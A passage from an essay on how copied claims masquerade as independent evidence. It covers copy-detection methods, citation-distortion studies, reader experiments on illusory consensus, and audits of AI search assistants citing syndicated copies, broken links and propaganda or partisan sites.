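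Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. If two people are each right five times in six and work independently, their agreement raises the probability that they are right from 83% to 96%. If they have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes about the same things, their agreement raises it even further. An accountant and an engineer who both accept the agency's report might be such a pair.

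In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) rejects Finnur Dellsén's attempt to prove formally that agreement among more independent experts is more reliable. Dellsén compared a more independent group of experts with a less independent one and assumed that both were equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it was true. Experts who influence each other agree more often overall, so this assumption means that all of their extra agreement must be on false hypotheses. The result reverses if the groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis. The mathematics alone can't show which assumption is right, because that depends on how the people involved think.

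Wright's objection doesn't show that the forty websites add evidence, because we know how someone rewrites a wire story without checking it, and the process is the same for true and false stories. The objection does matter when choosing between sources that checked the story. Wright argues that independence is valuable because experts with different skills and knowledge can challenge a hypothesis in more ways. Ten identical experts would be more like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

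### Estimating who copied whom

All of these calculations require knowing, or at least guessing, which sources copied. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, notes that false reports of Steve Jobs's death and of a second United Airlines bankruptcy both appeared in many places. The copies were not labelled as copies. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to estimate copying between databases from their entries alone.

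Like editors of manuscripts, they use shared errors to detect copying, but they also assign probabilities to those errors. Suppose that a source working alone is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Their formula then multiplies the odds that one of two sources depends on the other by 1.2 for each correct answer they share and by about 400 for each wrong answer they share, and divides the odds by 5 for each disagreement.

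Identifying the copiers requires knowing which answers are wrong, and vice versa, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two. They estimate who copied, count votes with less weight on the copies, use the winning answers to re-estimate the copying, and repeat until the results settle.

In the paper's small example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is entirely correct, while the fourth and fifth copied the third and added some mistakes. A majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. The method initially assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first two sources as well, because they agree on three entries. In the next round it treats those three entries as correct, and the probability falls to 0.18. The probability of copying stays high for the three sources that share wrong entries, and the vote now gets four scientists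 right. A version that also gives more weight to accurate sources gets all five right.

The discount is partial, because a copier may have supplied some entries itself. For example, three sources might agree when each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent and copiers copy 80% of their entries. The first source then counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.46, for a total of about 2.1 votes.

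Dong and colleagues tested this on 877 online bookstores' author lists for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A majority vote produced the correct list for 71%. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, adding weights for each store's estimated accuracy raised it to 87%, and allowing for similar spellings as well raised it to 89%. Weighting stores by accuracy without looking for copies reached only 79%. In simulations with many copiers, that method did worse than a majority vote, because a widely copied error makes every source that repeats it look accurate. An assistant that ranks sites by reputation and ignores copying could have the same problem.

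The bookstores are also a small test of the selection argument. Ten of them each seemed to have more than ten copiers, and a vote among those ten alone was right for only 58% of the books. They were much larger than average, with 460 listings each compared with 28, so other stores may have copied them for their size. Three of the four largest had estimated accuracies of about 0.55. But the ten averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.61 estimated for the 46 stores that covered enough of the test books to be checked. Mistakes are also less likely to cancel out in a vote among only ten stores. The most-copied stores may therefore have been somewhat more accurate than the rest, but copying them was less reliable than checking the books' covers.

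Careful copiers can easily fool the method. In one simulation with 25 honest sources, a thousand sources that copied all their values from a liar could not overturn a single true value. Six were enough when they copied only half of their values and made up the rest, because they looked independent. The method works best when each source covers many questions. Two bookstores may have hundreds of books in common, while two articles about bridges might share only four or five facts.

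Shared errors reveal dependence only if they can be recognised as errors. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of AI agents, which tend to make the same mistakes if they run on the same underlying model. It counts such a group as roughly one vote. But if the dependent agents are the majority, their shared mistakes are accepted as true and no longer count as evidence of dependence. The paper's method therefore judges dependence from provenance or the raw pattern of matching answers, rather than from the current best guess at the truth. Copies of a popular news story are usually the majority too, so an assistant has reason to follow links and credits back to the wire service before counting reports.

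### When the origin is the better source

The same arithmetic gives a rule for choosing between an origin, a copy and a secondary account whose writer checked the claim. If the agency's report has a ratio of 4, any retelling garbles the claim with probability 0.05, and a garbled claim is again a coin toss, then a copy one step away has a ratio of about 3.7. The copy can be as good as the origin if nothing was lost, but it can't be better evidence. It also adds nothing for a reader who already has the report, though the report can still help a reader who has the copy. Barnett compares this to getting an original document after seeing a photocopy.

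A careful reader who has the report can also lower the 4, perhaps to 1.5 if the inspectors visited only thirty bridges, but someone who has only the copy will keep using 4.

Now suppose an auditor rechecks the report, never rejects a correct claim, and catches half of the wrong ones. Her article is one retelling away from the report and can garble the claim like any other retelling, but its ratio is about 6.5, which makes it better evidence than the report. Reading both is better still, with a ratio of about 7.8. At this rate of garbling, a secondary writer needs to catch only about one in ten of the original source's mistakes for the article to be equally good evidence. A writer at the end of five retellings would have to catch more than half.

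The advantage is therefore easy to gain, but only for a writer who really checked, and only when the user asks about the bridges rather than about what the agency reported. An assistant may also be unable to tell an audit from a rewrite that sounds like one. If only one in five articles that look like this auditor's involved any checking, choosing such an article is no better than choosing the report.

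## How human writers and readers handle copied claims

Scientists have to list their sources, so a patient reader can trace a claim in a scientific paper back through the papers that repeated it. People who have done this found that writers had cited claims without looking at the evidence, and that sometimes there was no evidence.

### One claim in 242 papers

The most thorough of these studies concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed this belief and mapped the 675 citations among them that addressed it.

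Of the 214 citations to the experimental evidence, 94% went to four papers whose experiments supported the belief, and 6% went to six papers whose experiments weakened or refuted it. The quality of the evidence doesn't explain the difference. All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none gave proper counts of how many fibres were affected. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two more of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supporting ones, so other researchers were not simply favouring a famous group.

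Greenberg calls this pattern citation bias. He also describes *amplification*, in which papers with no data on a claim cite one another in support of it. He counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief, 95% of which ran through four review articles by one research group. The number of chains exaggerates the effect, because each new paper that cites a review adds a chain for every route that already runs through that review. Only 636 individual citations supported the belief, but that is still many more than the 21 for the critical view, and the concentration in four reviews is real.

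His third distortion is *invention*. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations for this point, nine led to papers that didn't address timing. Greenberg also found writers citing results as if they showed the opposite. One team found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited this as confirmation.

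The study measures what researchers believed and doesn't test whether the belief was true. It covers a single claim, which Greenberg chose. He did most of the classifying himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers. The review *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern for an operation that removes tumours after they have spread to the lungs. Among 51 follow-up studies of the operation and the papers they cited, an article questioning the operation's effectiveness received two citations. But the reviewers also seem to have picked a claim they doubted, so neither study shows how common the pattern is.

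An assistant that traced citations would not have avoided this problem. Starting from any of the reviews, it would have reached the four supporting papers, which are original sources, but it would have had no link to follow to the other six. Preferring reviews would not have helped, because according to Greenberg no review mentioned the critical data. A systematic review, or an assistant that searched separately for contrary results after finding the origin, would have had a better chance of finding the other six papers.

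### Copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), in *Read before you cite!*, tried to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Like the editors of medieval manuscripts, they looked for shared mistakes. They examined the citations of a famous 1973 physics paper, of which there were about 4,300. In 196 of these, the volume, page number or year was wrong, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times.

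By the editors' reasoning, the 151 authors who repeated an earlier misprint had probably copied the citation from another paper's reference list. If all 45 authors who introduced a misprint had consulted the original, then 45 of the 196 who misprinted the reference, or 23%, would have been readers. But some of the 45 probably made their mistake while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the paper in an earlier reference list, then either looks up the original or copies the reference, and occasionally adds a new misprint. Different versions of the model put the share of readers at 17% and 22%, and they announced that only about 20% of citers read the original.

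*Stochastic modeling of citation slips* extended the work to twelve papers. Estimates for individual papers varied widely, but the data were consistent with a single rate for all twelve, with a best estimate of 18%. The paper concluded that authors had copied 70 to 90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

The weak step in the estimate is assuming that people who copy a citation haven't read the paper. A physicist who studied the paper years ago may still take the page number from the nearest reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that this should be rare, since before the internet it took almost as much effort to copy a reference from a list as from the paper itself, but they accept that they can't rigorously prove it. They also count anyone who consulted the original or a reliable database as a reader, even if only to check the page number, which could make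 the estimate too high. The true share of readers could therefore be higher or lower than 20%.

Several smaller problems turn out to matter less:

- Some authors repeated their own misprints. Counting those repeats once raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%.
- The citation database introduced some of the errors itself. Of 88 misprints that the two authors checked against the citing articles, 16 were not in the articles.
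- Some slips are easier to make than others. But for chance to explain the misprint that appeared 78 times, about 40% of everyone who made a mistake would have had to make that one.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) point out in *Theory of citing* that misprinted citations are also an unfair sample of all citations, because people who copy inherit old misprints and people who look up the original mostly don't. The model is meant to allow for this, but it can't correct for famous papers being atypical. Authors are more likely to come across an obscure paper directly than a famous one, and for a whole physics journal, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about a third of citations came from people who had consulted the original.

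Page numbers are also not claims, so a small study by Hoerman and Nowicke, which Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, may be more relevant here. Two sociologists of science, Jonathan and Stephen Cole, had introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited the Coles and quoted the same passage. Six repeated all three distortions, so the quotation in those papers almost certainly came from the Coles rather than directly from Ortega.

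When writers change a claim they are copying, they tend to make it more interesting. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies* (2026), a surgical review, traced how later publications reported the field's most cited analysis of when doctors fail to remove an object without opening the abdomen. The analysis had found no significant effect of the object's size or of how long it had been inside the patient, but four later publications listed such factors as predictors of failure. Three others quoted the analysis correctly, and none made the opposite error. The review therefore took no numbers from secondary sources.

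Routine checks of citations can miss second-hand citing. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a systematic review of studies that compared citations with their sources, notes that some of these studies did not count it as an error when an author cited an intermediate source for someone else's finding. Those studies checked whether the cited source supported the claim, but not whether the claim originated there.

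### Claims that began with no evidence

According to a popular story, people think spinach is rich in iron because a nineteenth-century scientist misplaced a decimal point and recorded ten times too much iron. In the story, German chemists found the mistake in the 1930s, but by then nobody would give up the belief.

The Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal traced this story through the literature for a 2014 article called "Academic urban legends". According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, no paper cited a study from the 1930s that corrected an earlier one, the names of the German chemists changed from version to version, and there was no decimal error to correct. Much of the story's fame came from an article by the British doctor Terence Hamblin. Rekdal complains of that article's "complete lack of documentation" in a passage reproduced in a forum post,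 *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*. Earlier, in a 1972 lecture, the nutritionist Arnold Bender had said only that the fame of spinach "may well have grown from" a misplaced decimal point.

The people who repeated the story got its history wrong, but they were correct that spinach is an ordinary vegetable as far as iron is concerned. Rekdal credits the criminologist Mike Sutton with better explanations for the inflated early figures, such as contaminated samples or confusion between fresh and dried leaves. Tracing the matter properly is slow work. *Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2019), a later history of the spinach myths, is 82 pages long.

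In Rekdal's other example, Katherine Frost Bruner, an editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association, warned authors that an inaccurate reference was a monument to the writer's carelessness. Most people who have since quoted her on accuracy have misquoted her.

A copied claim can also return to the person who started it. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) investigates the claim that lichens dominate 8% of the Earth's land. Larson heard the figure as a graduate student in 1974, when the lichen expert Vernon Ahmadjian mentioned it in a seminar. Nobody asked where it came from. Larson repeated it at a conference in 1986 and in the published proceedings a year later, without naming Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian gave the figure in a *BioScience* article about lichens and cited Larson, evidently unaware that Larson had got it from him.

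Nobody has ever measured the area. Drotos and colleagues found the figure in 76 journal articles. Seventeen had changed the number, and at least eighteen had changed what it described, for example from the share of land that lichens dominate to the share they cover. Only three of the figure's 37 appearances in popular media had a citation. Someone following the citations would have reached Larson or Ahmadjian and could have reported that neither gave any evidence. But nobody could have discovered the circular sourcing from documents alone, because it began with an unrecorded remark.

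Circular sourcing has happened faster on Wikipedia. In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in his Wikipedia entry. Several news outlets, including *Bild* and Spiegel Online, copied the list with the extra name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for evidence that he was called Wilhelm, the Spiegel Online article served as the source. The user then explained the prank on BILDblog, a site that tracks errors in the German press. A reader who compared the encyclopedia with the news magazine would have found two respected sources in agreement. The order of events revealed the circular sourcing, and that order is easy to check because Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit.

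These are all cases that somebody noticed and thought worth writing up. They show that a false or baseless claim can spread through careful-looking publications for decades, but we can't tell from them what share of repeated claims are false or baseless.

### Many blogs, one source

*Internet Blogs, Polar Bears, and Climate-Change Denial by Proxy* (Harvey, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) examined 90 blogs, found through Google, that discussed both polar bears and sea ice. Half accepted the scientific evidence on global warming and half denied it or played it down. About 80% of the second group relied mainly on a single blog, Polar Bear Science, for the status of the bears. Its author, Susan Crockford, had published no peer-reviewed research on how sea ice affects polar bear populations. A reader who visited several of the blogs that relied on hers might mistake them for independent sources.

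The paper openly takes a side, and its fourteen authors include polar bear researchers, but the count of who cited whom doesn't depend on who is right about the bears. The paper doesn't give the same count for the science-based blogs, which may also have relied on a few prominent sources. Without that count, we can't tell whether dependence on one source is peculiar to climate denial or normal for blogs.

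A psychology paper about how people respond to copied claims, published a year later, slightly changed this finding. It cited Harvey and colleagues for the statement that "more than 80%" of the blogs relied on one source, but they had written "approximately 80%".

### What readers do with copies

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on how readers handle copied claims. In the first, 240 Americans recruited online, in three groups of 80, read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, plus one pessimistic article. The second group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. The third group, the baseline, read one optimistic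 article and one pessimistic one.

The second group came out 13 points above the baseline and only 2 points below the group whose articles cited four experts, so readers gave some weight to copies. They had noticed the names, since all three groups did much better than chance when asked afterwards to pick out the cited experts from a list.

One possible defence of these readers is the selection argument, since four journalists who all chose the same expert may have had good reason to. The second experiment tried to remove this defence by replacing the journalists with students. New participants read student essays about a tax proposal in Sweden, and the researchers told them that the students had been instructed to cite sources. Students lack the expertise to vet an economic institute. All the supporting essays also contained the same six facts, so four gave readers no more information than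 one. If readers had been giving credit for journalists' vetting, most of the bonus for copies should have disappeared, but it was still 11 points, compared with 12 for four separate sources.

This weakens the selection argument as an explanation but doesn't rule it out. Yousif and colleagues concede that participants might have seen even students as a filter, for instance by assuming that all four had picked the most persuasive source available.

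The researchers then tried three other changes. In the third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating. In the fourth, they first said whether articles that agree are more believable when each cites its own source or when all cite the same one. In the fifth, the articles were about a reported bear sighting at a high school instead of economics.

| Experiment | Four sources: points above baseline | One source cited four times: points above baseline |
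|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| 3. As 1, with sources identified first | 14 | 11 |
| 4. As 1, only people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| 5. A bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

The paper's abstract describes readers as "equally confident" in both kinds of agreement, which slightly overstates the data. Judging from the reported statistics, each gap in the first three experiments has a margin of error of about six points. Together, they suggest an average discount of two points that could plausibly be as large as five. When the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifth of ratings in each group in the third experiment, the group with one source was significantly less confident than the group with four. The six-point gap in the fourth experiment was not statistically significant,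 but it is based on about half of the participants. Readers may well have discounted the copies slightly, but they were far from treating four copies as one source.

Half of the people in the fourth experiment said beforehand that separate sources were more believable. A third saw no difference, and 16% preferred articles that all cited the same source. The table shows only the first group, who stated the right principle but mostly failed to apply it a few minutes later.

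The exception was the bear sighting, where four articles all depended on one student's account and participants gave the extra three almost no weight. Readers seem to understand that repeating a sighting doesn't add another witness, but they seem to lose track of this when the articles repeat an expert's judgement.

### Was it an illusion?

Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) proposed that readers had been unsure whether the four experts were independent. Four economists who forecast Japan's growth may all be using the same government statistics, whereas four students who see a bear are clearly each relying on their own observation. When Connor Desai and colleagues made it clear that the sources were independent, readers gave more weight to several sources than to one repeated source, and the illusion shrank.

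This fits the bear result well and makes the readers look more sensible, since someone who suspects that four experts share their data is right not to treat them as four independent sources. But it explains only half of the original finding. Doubts about the four experts should pull their score down towards the baseline, but they don't explain why one expert, cited four times, scored 13 points above the baseline. Perhaps reading an argument repeatedly makes it more familiar and so more convincing, though the three extra articles about the bear had little effect. Selection may account for some of the rest.

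Averages also hide differences between people. A gap of a few points could mean that everyone discounts copies slightly, or that a few people discount them fully and the rest not at all. When Alister and colleagues (2025) looked at individuals, only a minority consistently favoured independent agreement over repeated agreement. Making it clear which sources are independent can therefore improve the average without getting most readers to follow the right rule.

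The experiments can show that the change in sources caused any difference in confidence, because participants were assigned to their groups at random. The citation studies can't establish causes, since nobody knows what the researchers behind the 242 papers Greenberg studied had read or why they cited what they did. But the experiments are artificial. Participants saw anonymous articles on subjects that most of them probably didn't care about, couldn't look anything up, and gave a single rating with no right answer. The citation studies looked at professionals working in their own field, with libraries available and reputations at stake, and many of them still passed on claims they hadn't checked.

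### From people to models

Developers train language models on text that people wrote, and often train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Both kinds of training could pass these habits on. The 8% figure for lichens appears in scores of articles and websites, while few texts point out that nobody measured it, so a model's training data will contain the claim far more often than the correction. And if raters respond to links as participants responded to articles in the Japan experiment, they will trust an answer with four links to rewrites of one wire story nearly as much as an answer with four separate sources. Training on those ratings would then do little to teach a model to check for the difference.

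None of the studies in this section trained or tested a model, so this is a prediction. It could be wrong, because developers can tell raters to open the links and check where each page got its information. The training text also includes Langlois and Seignobos, statistics textbooks and Rekdal's article, and a model might apply their advice more consistently than a tired person does. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants gave the right answer when asked about sources in general, but that answer did not reliably predict how they handled five actual articles. A model that can explain why copies add no evidence might likewise fail to apply this when it reads them, so researchers have to test it by giving it copies to read.

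## Audits of deployed assistants

Audits are the most direct way to learn whether assistants cite original sources or copies. Researchers ask an assistant questions and follow the links in its answers. They see only what a user sees, so they can show that the assistant linked to a rewrite, but they usually can't tell which other pages its search found.

### Finding the source of a quotation

The audits closest to source tracing come from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. For the first, *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT where each of 200 quotations had appeared, using ten from each of 20 publishers. Pasting any of the quotations into Google or Bing would have brought up the source article among the first three results. ChatGPT was partly or entirely wrong about 153 of them and expressed doubt only seven times.

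Some of the wrong answers linked to copies of the original article. One quotation came from an interactive *New York Times* article about an endangered whale species. The *Times* was suing OpenAI and had blocked all of its crawlers. ChatGPT linked to DMS Retail, a website that had plagiarised the article's full text but left out its graphics. Another quotation came from *MIT Technology Review*, which allowed OpenAI's search crawler, but ChatGPT linked to Government Technology, which had syndicated the piece. Blocking may push an assistant towards copies, but an assistant can also link to one even when it can access the original.

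The syndicated copy and the plagiarised page both give the reader the article's words. Citing a syndicated copy mostly harms the publisher, which loses the credit and the visit. Citing a plagiarised page also harms the reader, who can't see who did the reporting and so can't judge it. Mat Honan, the editor of *MIT Technology Review*, told the researchers that he had also seen assistants cite rewritten versions of original reporting. A rewrite can change the claim itself, as it did when "need repair" became "unsafe".

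OpenAI called the Tow Center's test atypical and complained that the center had withheld its data before publication. Few people paste a quotation into ChatGPT and ask who published it, as the test did. But the task has a known right answer, unlike most questions about sources, and matching exact words should be easier than tracing a paraphrased claim.

For the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, the researchers then gave eight tools a similar task. The tools were ChatGPT, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and two versions of xAI's Grok. Each tool received 200 excerpts, for 1,600 queries in all, and for each one had to name the article, publisher, date and web address.

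Together, the assistants answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in 15 answers and never declined to answer. Its 134 errors aren't directly comparable with its 153 in the first test, which used different excerpts and also counted a wrong date as an error. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often.

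Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often made up a URL even when it had identified the right article. More than half of Gemini's answers also contained invented or broken links. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

The Tow Center's tests again found assistants citing copies of articles. Although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial republication for one. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited a *USA Today* article republished on Yahoo News. The Tow Center gives examples like these but no total, so its tests don't show how often assistants linked to copies.

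Each tool received each excerpt only once, and the same tool can give different answers to the same query. In the first test, the researchers asked ChatGPT twice about the same *Washington Post* quotation. It attributed the quotation to the *New York Times* on one attempt and gave the correct article with a working link on the other.

Both tests also treated the publisher's own page as the original. A link to a *Tribune* article summarising a state audit would have counted as correct, although the claim began in the audit. The tests therefore measure whether assistants can find the first publisher of a text, which is only part of tracing a claim to its origin.

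These findings cover products from 2024 and early 2025. Invented links now seem to be a problem of those older products, since every URL in the 2026 logs that Chen and Koudas collected came from the model's own searches. Links to copies are more likely to have persisted, because many large news sites still block AI crawlers, while their syndication partners and imitators often don't.

### What licensing deals changed

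Some AI companies pay publishers for access to their articles. In the Tow Center's tests, these deals did not guarantee correct citations. *Time* had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, and the tools identified its articles more accurately than most. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the *Chronicle*'s ten excerpts and gave no link for that one.

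Deals with AI companies may have more effect on how often an assistant cites a publisher. When ChatGPT's search was new, Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, compared it with Google on the day's most popular searches, about a shooting in Orlando, a football result and the model Heidi Klum. Google's results included two local broadcasters. ChatGPT returned the *New York Post*, Reuters and *Vogue*. The owners of the *Post* and *Vogue* had signed deals with OpenAI.

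A much larger count from June 2026 showed a similar pattern. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, the companies Press Ranger and OtterlyAI matched 129.3 million citations across seven AI platforms. On ChatGPT, news pages from OpenAI's licensing partners averaged 10.2 citations each, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. Google's and Perplexity's partners had no comparable advantage on those companies' platforms.

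The deals may not have caused the gap. OpenAI's partners include some of the best-known publishers, whose pages might have attracted more citations anyway. Partners also have little reason to block OpenAI's crawler, since they have already sold the company access to their articles. The averages mix investigations with rewritten wire stories, so even a real advantage for partners could leave original reporting no better off.

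### Council websites and local papers

The Tow Center's tests count a news article as the right source, but for many local questions the right source may be a council's minutes or a police statement. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) describes a study by the company Searchable, which sent 30,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's two AI search features. The prompts used 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, on topics such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. The answers contained 244,725 citations to about 10,000 websites.

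ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. For questions about crime, police websites made up 57.8% of sources and appeared in 95.9% of answers. Wales Online, in eighteenth place, was the only local title among the 20 news sources ChatGPT cited most for local questions.

The 0.9% figure calls for caution. Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cites local papers 21.2% of the time and national papers 18.8%, even for local questions, but doesn't explain how these figures fit with the first, and they can't all be shares of the same total. Perhaps the larger ones are shares of news citations alone, in which case official pages displaced national papers as well as local ones. Searchable also has a commercial interest in striking reports about who gets left out, because they help advertise the service offered on its *Live AI Search Data & Reports*, where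 businesses can pay to monitor how AI platforms mention their brands.

If the pattern is roughly right, ChatGPT often did at least the first step of what Langlois and Seignobos would have asked. A council's minutes are usually the original source for claims about what the council decided, so an assistant that instead cited a newspaper's summary of the minutes would be doing worse.

But the official page is the original source only for what officials chose to publish. The agency's report omits that inspectors skipped the bridges on the busiest road, which only the local reporter discovered. An assistant that always relied on the agency would cite a primary document but never tell the user about the skipped bridges. Searchable's figures can't be used to measure how often this happens, because they are based on classifying websites rather than claims.

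British research gives some idea of what would be lost. *Local news provision and local public service performance*, a study on the government's website, drew on interviews with local journalists and council officials. A slight majority of the officials said that local papers can alert them to new issues, and the interviewees' examples ranged from potholes to the local causes of homelessness. One interviewee said that a newspaper had told the council about misinformation that would otherwise have caused a riot. A minority said that local news didn't make them more aware of key issues. Journalists benefit from such findings, but the officials had less reason to overstate the value of papers that criticise them.

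In cases like these, a user who asks when the road will reopen needs the repair schedule, which may be on the council's page. If the user asks why the council ignored the road for two years, they probably need the complaint that led to the schedule, which may be in the newspaper.

### Credit and payment

The local reporter in the bridge example may have spent weeks on the inspection files. If forty sites rewrite her story within hours and an assistant cites one of them, the rewriter gets the credit and any visitors. The Tow Center quotes a letter from Danielle Coffey, head of the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, in which she argues that publishers can't earn money from their work or pay journalists if they can't opt out of mass copying. Assistants would then have less original reporting to retrieve.

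Citing the right page would only partly solve the problem. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and some of those may do so only occasionally. An accurate link would give the reporter recognition but might bring her newspaper very little advertising money.

OpenAI says it supports publishers by directing ChatGPT users to their work through summaries, quotes and links. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, it also says it is the only major AI company with partnerships with leading British publishers. A better reply to the publishers is that nobody owns a fact. Copyright protects the reporter's sentences but not her discovery that the inspectors skipped a road, and newspapers have long repeated one another's discoveries without paying.

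That reply is somewhat persuasive as an argument against paying for every fact, but it is a weak argument against giving credit. An assistant can name its source in half a sentence, as a newspaper can when it follows up a rival's scoop. Naming the reporter's paper also tells the user that the claim rests on one newspaper's reading of the files, and lets them check it.

Payment raises problems that better citations can't solve. Deals depend on bargaining power, and Honan, whose magazine is far better known than most local papers, told the Tow Center that publishers had little. Paying for each citation would reward the forty rewriters whenever the assistant failed to recognise them. Local reporting also benefits people who never read it, such as drivers on a road that the council repaired because of a story. There is a good case that somebody should pay for that benefit, but it isn't obvious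 that an AI company should.

### Many sites, one message

Publishers can also flood the web deliberately. The Pravda network's about 150 websites mostly republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time.

An earlier NewsGuard audit, reported in June 2024, similarly found that a third of chatbot responses repeated invented stories from Russian sites posing as local newspapers (Sadeghi, 2024). John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created those sites. A year later, NewsGuard found that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

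Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the scale of the Pravda problem in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly while warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They argued that chatbots refer to such sites when reliable outlets have published little on a subject, a gap known as a data void. If so, the references mainly result from a lack of reliable coverage rather than from the network corrupting the models.

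The two audits don't necessarily contradict each other. NewsGuard starts from false claims it knows the network has spread, and it words some of its questions to invite the falsehood. Its 33% figure is a reasonable estimate for people who have already seen one of those claims and ask about it in similar ways, but it is far too high for everyone who asks about Russia or Ukraine. Neither team sampled questions from real users, so the rate that ordinary people encounter remains unknown.

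In a more recent comparison, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, although both cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if, for example, it repeated a false claim as true or left a false premise unchallenged. It counted a search engine as failing only if the relevant links on the first page offered nothing but false information. That standard is generous to search engines, since one good link would be enough to pass, so the lower failure rate counts in the chatbots' favour. The results also show that an assistant can cite a propaganda site and still give a correct answer, perhaps by citing it as the place where a false story began.

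If the data-void explanation is right, source tracing could help modestly. An assistant that finds an obscure claim only on one network's pages could tell the user that no independent outlet seems to have confirmed it, though tracing wouldn't supply the reliable reporting that is missing.

Before the 2026 American midterm elections, political groups ran websites that looked like local newspapers. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind, and published the results in *Politico* in September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site.

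ChatGPT had the highest rate, 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, 29.2%. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so the two would differ by ten answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often in that period, so the chatbots may have found more of their pages.

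Because the questions involved the sites under test, the 48.2% doesn't measure how often such sites appear in answers to election questions in general. NewsGuard recorded what the chatbots cited, not whether the cited articles were false or changed anyone's vote. NewsGuard sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its own ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The finding that only one answer mentioned a site's politics is harder to dismiss, since it concerns answers that already cited such a site.

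Tracing claims to their original source would have missed these sites, because an article in *The Alaska Independent* may itself be the original source. Readers need to know that American Independent Media runs the site and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs a competing one called *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated newspaper, identified both groups through its own reporting. The professional fact checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study would probably have found the newspaper's article by searching for the sites' names. An assistant can run the same search, but it has to look up the publisher as well as the claim.

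### What citation benchmarks score

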